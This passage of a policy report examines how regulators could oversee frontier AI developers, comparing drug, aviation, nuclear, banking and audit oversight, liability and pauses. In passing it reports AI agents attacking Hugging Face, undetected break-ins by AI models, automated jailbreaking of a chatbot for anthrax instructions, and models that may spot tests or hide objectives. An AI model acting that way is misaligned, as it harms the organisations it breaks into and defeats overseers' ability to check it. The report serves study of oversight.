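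The developer also holds the logs. Before the attack on Hugging Face, even the OpenAI leaders who handled incidents did not know what other staff had seen, so an outside official would probably not have known which records to request. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission had heard about the attack earlier, but also from OpenAI.

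Even a well-staffed body may learn little about training, where models acquire their behaviour. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers are not told how developers create and train the leading models. AISI, however, refers to having "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts may be true, since developers choose what AISI sees and may share some methods but withhold the details.

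Developers often have a newer model than the one a regulator is studying. The Commission, for example, waited a long time for access to Mythos. A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews found that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between policymaking and technology, and that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

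Public bodies do have one advantage in knowledge because they can compare companies. Each developer knows its own models best but rarely sees inside a rival's. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT. A regulator that had examined several companies' safeguards could notice that one lacked a protection the others considered basic.

### Can regulators use AI to catch up?

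AI agents could do some of the work that regulators can't hire people for. They can already read records too long for any human team, as they did in the inquiry at OpenAI, and they can run large numbers of attacks on a model's safeguards. To get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, AISI's testers used an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it answered.

Judging whether safety research is any good is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could identify which of two proposed safety experiments experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, researchers rated them, and the final test had 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

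Random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/92), or about 5 percentage points. The best model's score was therefore less than two standard deviations above chance, and with several models in the test, one might do that well by luck. The human score was more than five standard deviations above chance. Newer models have not clearly improved. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

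Experts might agree less than 77% of the time on an ordinary pair of proposals, because Anthropic explains that the researchers deliberately looked for cases where humans agree. A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement objected that both the experts and the models had too little time. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might do better with more effort.

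TASTE measures taste in research, not regulatory work, but an official reviewing a safety case has to make similar judgements, such as whether an experiment would reveal deception. On this evidence, regulators shouldn't leave those judgements to a model. They could use one for work that people can check quickly, such as searching 5,000 pages of a developer's documents for contradictions. If it listed 40 and half were mistaken, an official could discard the mistakes in an afternoon.

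The AI's answer is harder to rely on when it finds no contradictions. To test it, the regulator could plant 20 contradictions in a copy of the documents and count how many the AI found. If it found 18, officials would have some reason to trust it when it reported none, provided the real contradictions were no harder to spot than the planted ones.

A regulator's AI assistant would probably come from one of the companies the regulator oversees. The regulator could inspect each developer with a different company's model, but it would then have to keep one company's secrets from another, for instance by running the model on its own computers. Developers can also use AI, including models they haven't released, to prepare their submissions. Cheap AI labour may still help the regulator more, because the regulator is the one short of staff, but it could also leave officials with far more pages to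 read.

### Could a small team be enough?

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator does not need many inspectors. If the AI Office followed Touzet's advice to focus on the leading developers and assigned all 38 members of the AI safety team to five companies, seven or eight people would watch each company full time.

Strong legal powers also save labour. In an hour, an official can write a demand for every alignment test of a new model. The developer then has to assemble the answer and risks a fine if it is misleading. AISI lacks such powers, but its skilled testers have found things that a much larger team without their skill might have missed. It published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its testers also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, despite the chatbot's safeguards.

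This argument is convincing for targeted work, such as testing one model's safeguards or checking whether a company kept a promise, but weaker for continuous supervision. The Commission recognises four kinds of systemic risk, so seven or eight people per developer means about two for each kind, and they would have to follow every new model and every significant change to the old ones. The team would also have no time left for the less prominent of the more than 30 companies that received the AI Office's first requests.

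Who is on the team also matters more than its size. A regulator with 38 people may depend on two or three who understand how to look for hidden objectives, and any of them could leave for a developer or another public body. In 2025, at least two people moved from the AI Office, which has legal powers, to AISI, which does not.

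## Which ways of checking have worked in other industries, and would they work for AI?

Medicines agencies, aviation authorities, nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors all oversee companies that know more about their products than officials do. Proposals for regulating AI now copy each of these arrangements. The borrowed methods work well for checking what a developer did, but much less well for checking whether its model is aligned. The older regulators had accepted ways to test safety, and there is no accepted way to test alignment.

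### Approval before sale

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company first tests the drug on animals and then on people, in three phases. The FDA's public guide gives typical figures:

| Phase | People in the trial | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose is safe? | About 70% |
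| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the shares shows that only about six or seven in every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The FDA had more than 18,000 employees in 2024, at least 250 times as many as the AI Office's two enforcement teams, although those employees also oversee food, tobacco and medical devices. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on medicines. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in the 2025 budget year. Critics worry that the fees make the agency dependent on the industry, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot seek U.S. approval from a more lenient regulator.

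The FDA's best-known success was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, refused to approve it in 1960 because the evidence of safety was too thin. But trials can miss uncommon harms. By the rule of three, if nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, that shows only that its rate is probably below one in 1,000. The maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004, after five years on sale, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

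The FDA often asks for more studies after it approves a drug, when it has less leverage. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugmakers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator would therefore do better to get evidence before a release than to accept a promise of it later.

Several writers want a similar agency for AI, for example in Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the AI industry, calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage at which to intervene. Part of that power, Carpenter and Ezell explain, is that a drug company also needs the agency's approval for its next product, so it has a lasting reason to behave well. That incentive could be even stronger for AI developers, because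 they release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

However, Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI meets few of the conditions that make the approval system work for drugs. A drug is a fixed molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. But developers and their customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. A model can also do damage before anyone sells it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can be stored safely. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about sales would not have covered them.

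Approval could start earlier, before a large training run. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such runs need huge data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power may be able to detect them. But there is no finished model to test at that stage.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy. It adds that large companies can survive delays that would ruin a startup. A law that covered only the few largest developers would largely answer the objection about startups. The objection about lost economic benefits is harder to answer, especially if the tests cannot distinguish good models from bad ones, because the public would then lose those benefits during the delay and gain little safety.

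### Letting the manufacturer certify

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported as early as 1993 that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of its certification work.

Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

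The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight. It found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing later admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

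A good estimate of the risk did not prevent the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. After the first, the FAA calculated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

Still, delegation was part of a system with an excellent safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a major American passenger airline killed more than one person. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which employees may act on its behalf, and banned manufacturers from interfering with those employees.

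AI developers already do most of their own safety testing, and no authority approves the employees who do it. A plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would delegate testing to an industry body instead. According to Lawfare, the plan is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Testers at such a body would not depend on one developer for their salaries, but the industry as a whole could still press for weak rules.

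*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would limit what private checkers may decide. They could eventually judge whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. This division is sensible, but it leaves little alignment work to delegate, because there is no settled standard for checking a model for hidden objectives as there is for checking an aircraft wing. A checker would first have to decide what evidence is good enough.

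### Inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They work there every day, can go almost anywhere in the plant, and leave after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to its staff.

Regulators can miss serious problems even with daily access to a site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have found the corrosion but had worked from incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant.

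The Federal Reserve keeps similar standing teams at the largest banks. Carpenter and Ezell estimate that the US has over 60,000 bank examiners, although the official job category they use also appears to include people at private firms. A large staff has not prevented bank failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

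Americans for Responsible Innovation would copy the Federal Reserve's teams. Its plan covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates the plan with a fictional developer, Unicorn AI:

1. A team of 10 to 12 examiners moves in permanently. They can read internal test results and records of who reported which problem to whom, but they have no say in research or product decisions.
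2. The company announces 45 days in advance that it wants to start using a new model internally.
3. A separate team from a national laboratory gets 30 days to test a version without its safeguards, using tests that the company has never seen.
4. The testers find that the model has crossed a threshold for hacking ability that the company's own tests had placed just out of reach.
5. The lead examiner sends a letter of findings, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. It cannot use the model internally in the meantime, because its own published framework says so.

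A standing team learns what is normal at the company. If a test that used to take six weeks takes two, the examiners notice and ask why. Because the team already knows the company, it can also start work sooner than visiting inspectors. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) reports that planning a bank examination can take a couple of months before the examiners test anything.

The plan is also affordable. Unicorn is the 12th company in the scheme, so resident teams for all 12 would need 120 to 144 people. If each person cost $250,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be $30 million to $36 million a year. That is more than CAISI's budget but tiny compared with what developers spend.

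However, Unicorn's story depends on hacking ability, which a single demonstration can establish. The plan also requires frameworks to cover misalignment and loss of control, but neither document explains how the testers would detect a hidden objective. The examiners would be most useful for noticing that a company had ignored signs of misalignment, as OpenAI did.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was voluntarily giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for a law requiring every frontier developer to accept them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people, its staff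 have close social ties to AI companies' staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The last objection is the most important, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Boero (2026), in the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirmed that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check most of METR's reasons for its conclusions. Government examiners would probably keep such evidence secret too, but they could act on it.

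On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but finds that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Auditors whom the client pays

Every company listed on an American stock exchange must hire an independent auditor to check its accounts. The company pays, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and the scandal put Andersen out of business.

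Congress responded in 2002 with a law that bans auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. The lead auditor must change every five years, and a committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, hires the auditor. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors' work.

Auditing has detailed standards and more than 20 years of public inspection, but the board still finds many faults. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had signed off on the accounts without enough evidence. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit does not mean the accounts were wrong.

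AI auditing has the same conflict of interest and few of the protections. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic is paying for the work, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

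The White House accord that six developers signed in September has a similar gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly notes that it requires outside assessments without defining who may do them or what makes an assessor independent. Two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules.

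Some proposals would license the auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would have independent organisations audit developers under the Commerce Department's supervision, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks no healthy market of such organisations exists yet, so it would have government examiners do all the auditing at first. Later, each developer would be audited twice in each area of risk, once by an auditor it chose and once by the government or an auditor the government assigned. Developers would pay into a fund controlled by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer.

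The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes letting the industry pay for shared testing tools, but not for defining what "safe" means.

These rules deal well with biased or careless auditors. If the developer's chosen auditor finds nothing and the government's finds a serious problem, the regulator knows what to investigate. But if the model recognises both auditors' tests as tests, both may reach the same wrong conclusion. A financial auditor can confirm a company's cash by writing to its bank. An AI auditor can check a developer's claims about its procedures against its records, but has no outside party to ask about a model's objectives.

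### Liability and insurance

Liability for damage could make AI developers careful enough that a regulator would not have to judge a model's safety in advance. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and letting courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe it could never have paid for. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect developers and charge more for riskier models.

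Insurers set prices from past losses. Suppose an AI agent deletes customers' files in 200 of every 100,000 contracts, at an average cost of $5,000. The expected loss is 0.002 × $5,000, or $10 per contract, and an insurer can add a margin and sell the cover. It can also offer a discount for safeguards that reduce the number of claims. Some cover of this kind exists. Desai also describes a new certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1, whose holders must pass technical tests every quarter.

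Insurers would find it much harder to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose ten developers have each run frontier models for four years without causing one. By the rule of three, those 40 company-years put the upper limit on each developer's annual risk at 3/40, or 7.5%. For a $10 billion loss, the fair yearly premium for each developer could be anything from almost nothing to $750 million. That range holds only if next year's models are no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

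In 1957, insurers had no record of reactor accidents and would not cover the full risk of nuclear power, so Congress limited the operators' liability. Today each plant buys $500 million of private insurance, and the operators share the cost of damage above that, up to about $16 billion in total. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The insurance has worked, but it has not had to cover a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and the public carries the risk above the limit.

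A similar scheme for AI would compensate victims of moderate accidents and give developers a reason to prevent them. It would deter less in the worst cases, because no company can pay more than it owns. Victims could also struggle to prove the cause, and they cannot sue over a break-in they never notice.

### Did the test come before the regulator?

Regulators in the older industries could all define failure and had some way to measure it. Doctors can detect liver damage with a blood test, and Carpenter and Ezell note that medical researchers have studied that risk for decades. Engineers can measure how much steel is left in a reactor lid, and accountants can compare a company's books with its bank statements. The failures at Boeing, Davis-Besse and Enron happened because people hid, missed or ignored facts that existing methods could have revealed. But no existing method could show that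 a frontier model has no hidden objective, even if everyone involved were honest and competent.

One reply is that regulators helped create those methods. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski argues, in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The history supports her argument. Before 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new medicine was safe but not that it worked. After Congress added the second requirement, the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products already on sale and found about 1,000 ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

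But scientists outside the FDA invented the controlled trial, in which some patients get the drug and others do not. British researchers published a famous one, on a tuberculosis treatment, in 1948. Carpenter and Ezell likewise describe the FDA's standards as growing alongside advances in pharmacology that happened partly outside the agency. For example, its system of trial phases owed much to cancer researchers at another public body. The 1962 law made companies use a method that scientists already had, but alignment researchers do not yet have an equivalent.

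Medicine also offers a more hopeful comparison. Patients may feel better just because they know they are getting a treatment, much as a model may behave better because it knows it is being tested. Researchers control for this by giving some patients a dummy pill and not telling anyone who got which. Hiding a test from a model may be harder than disguising a pill from a patient, though, because each new model may be better than the last at spotting tests.

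A regulator could still start demanding evidence before the science is complete. It could require each developer to run auditing games like Anthropic's on its own models, giving outside teams a mix of unaltered copies and copies with planted objectives. The developer would have to report how often the teams caught the altered copies and how often they wrongly flagged unaltered ones. Developers would then have a reason to improve these figures, as drug companies had a reason to run better trials. The games would involve only planted objectives, but the results would be better evidence than developers have to supply today.

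### Slowing down

If nobody can verify alignment yet, developers could slow their work on more capable models while researchers work on the problem. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

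Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's pause will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic paused one stage of its work and continued its other research. It comes from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. A delay can be commercially expensive for a company and still give the world little extra time.

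Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

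These figures assume that developers apply the waiting period to every new model from now on. An inspector could use records of which models a company's researchers used to check whether the company observed the waiting period, without knowing anything about the models' objectives.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, which will require a deal with China. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the government to try to negotiate that deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. He believes that companies can build AI safely if they slow down somewhat. The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone will find a reliable way to align and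 check these systems, because slowing down by a few months will not be enough if that takes a decade.

### Preparing for failures

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the models themselves. They expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they want alignment to be only one of many defences against it. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. They also think people and organisations change slowly, which would limit how fast AI transforms society and give institutions time to adapt.

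The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this case, because the company's security shut the agents out even though nobody had verified their alignment. The same defences would have helped against a criminal or a foreign government. But at least two organisations failed to notice break-ins by Anthropic's models, so this level of security is far from universal.

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can protect against the risks. A water company that lets an AI agent run its pumps could limit how far the agent can change the pressure, keep backups that the agent cannot reach, and train staff to run the pumps by hand.

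Unlike alignment, this kind of safety has a simple test. A regulator can order the water company to switch off its AI for a day and see whether people still have water. But the test covers only the failures its designers thought of. Carpenter and Ezell note that financial stress tests took place before the 2008 crisis, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices.
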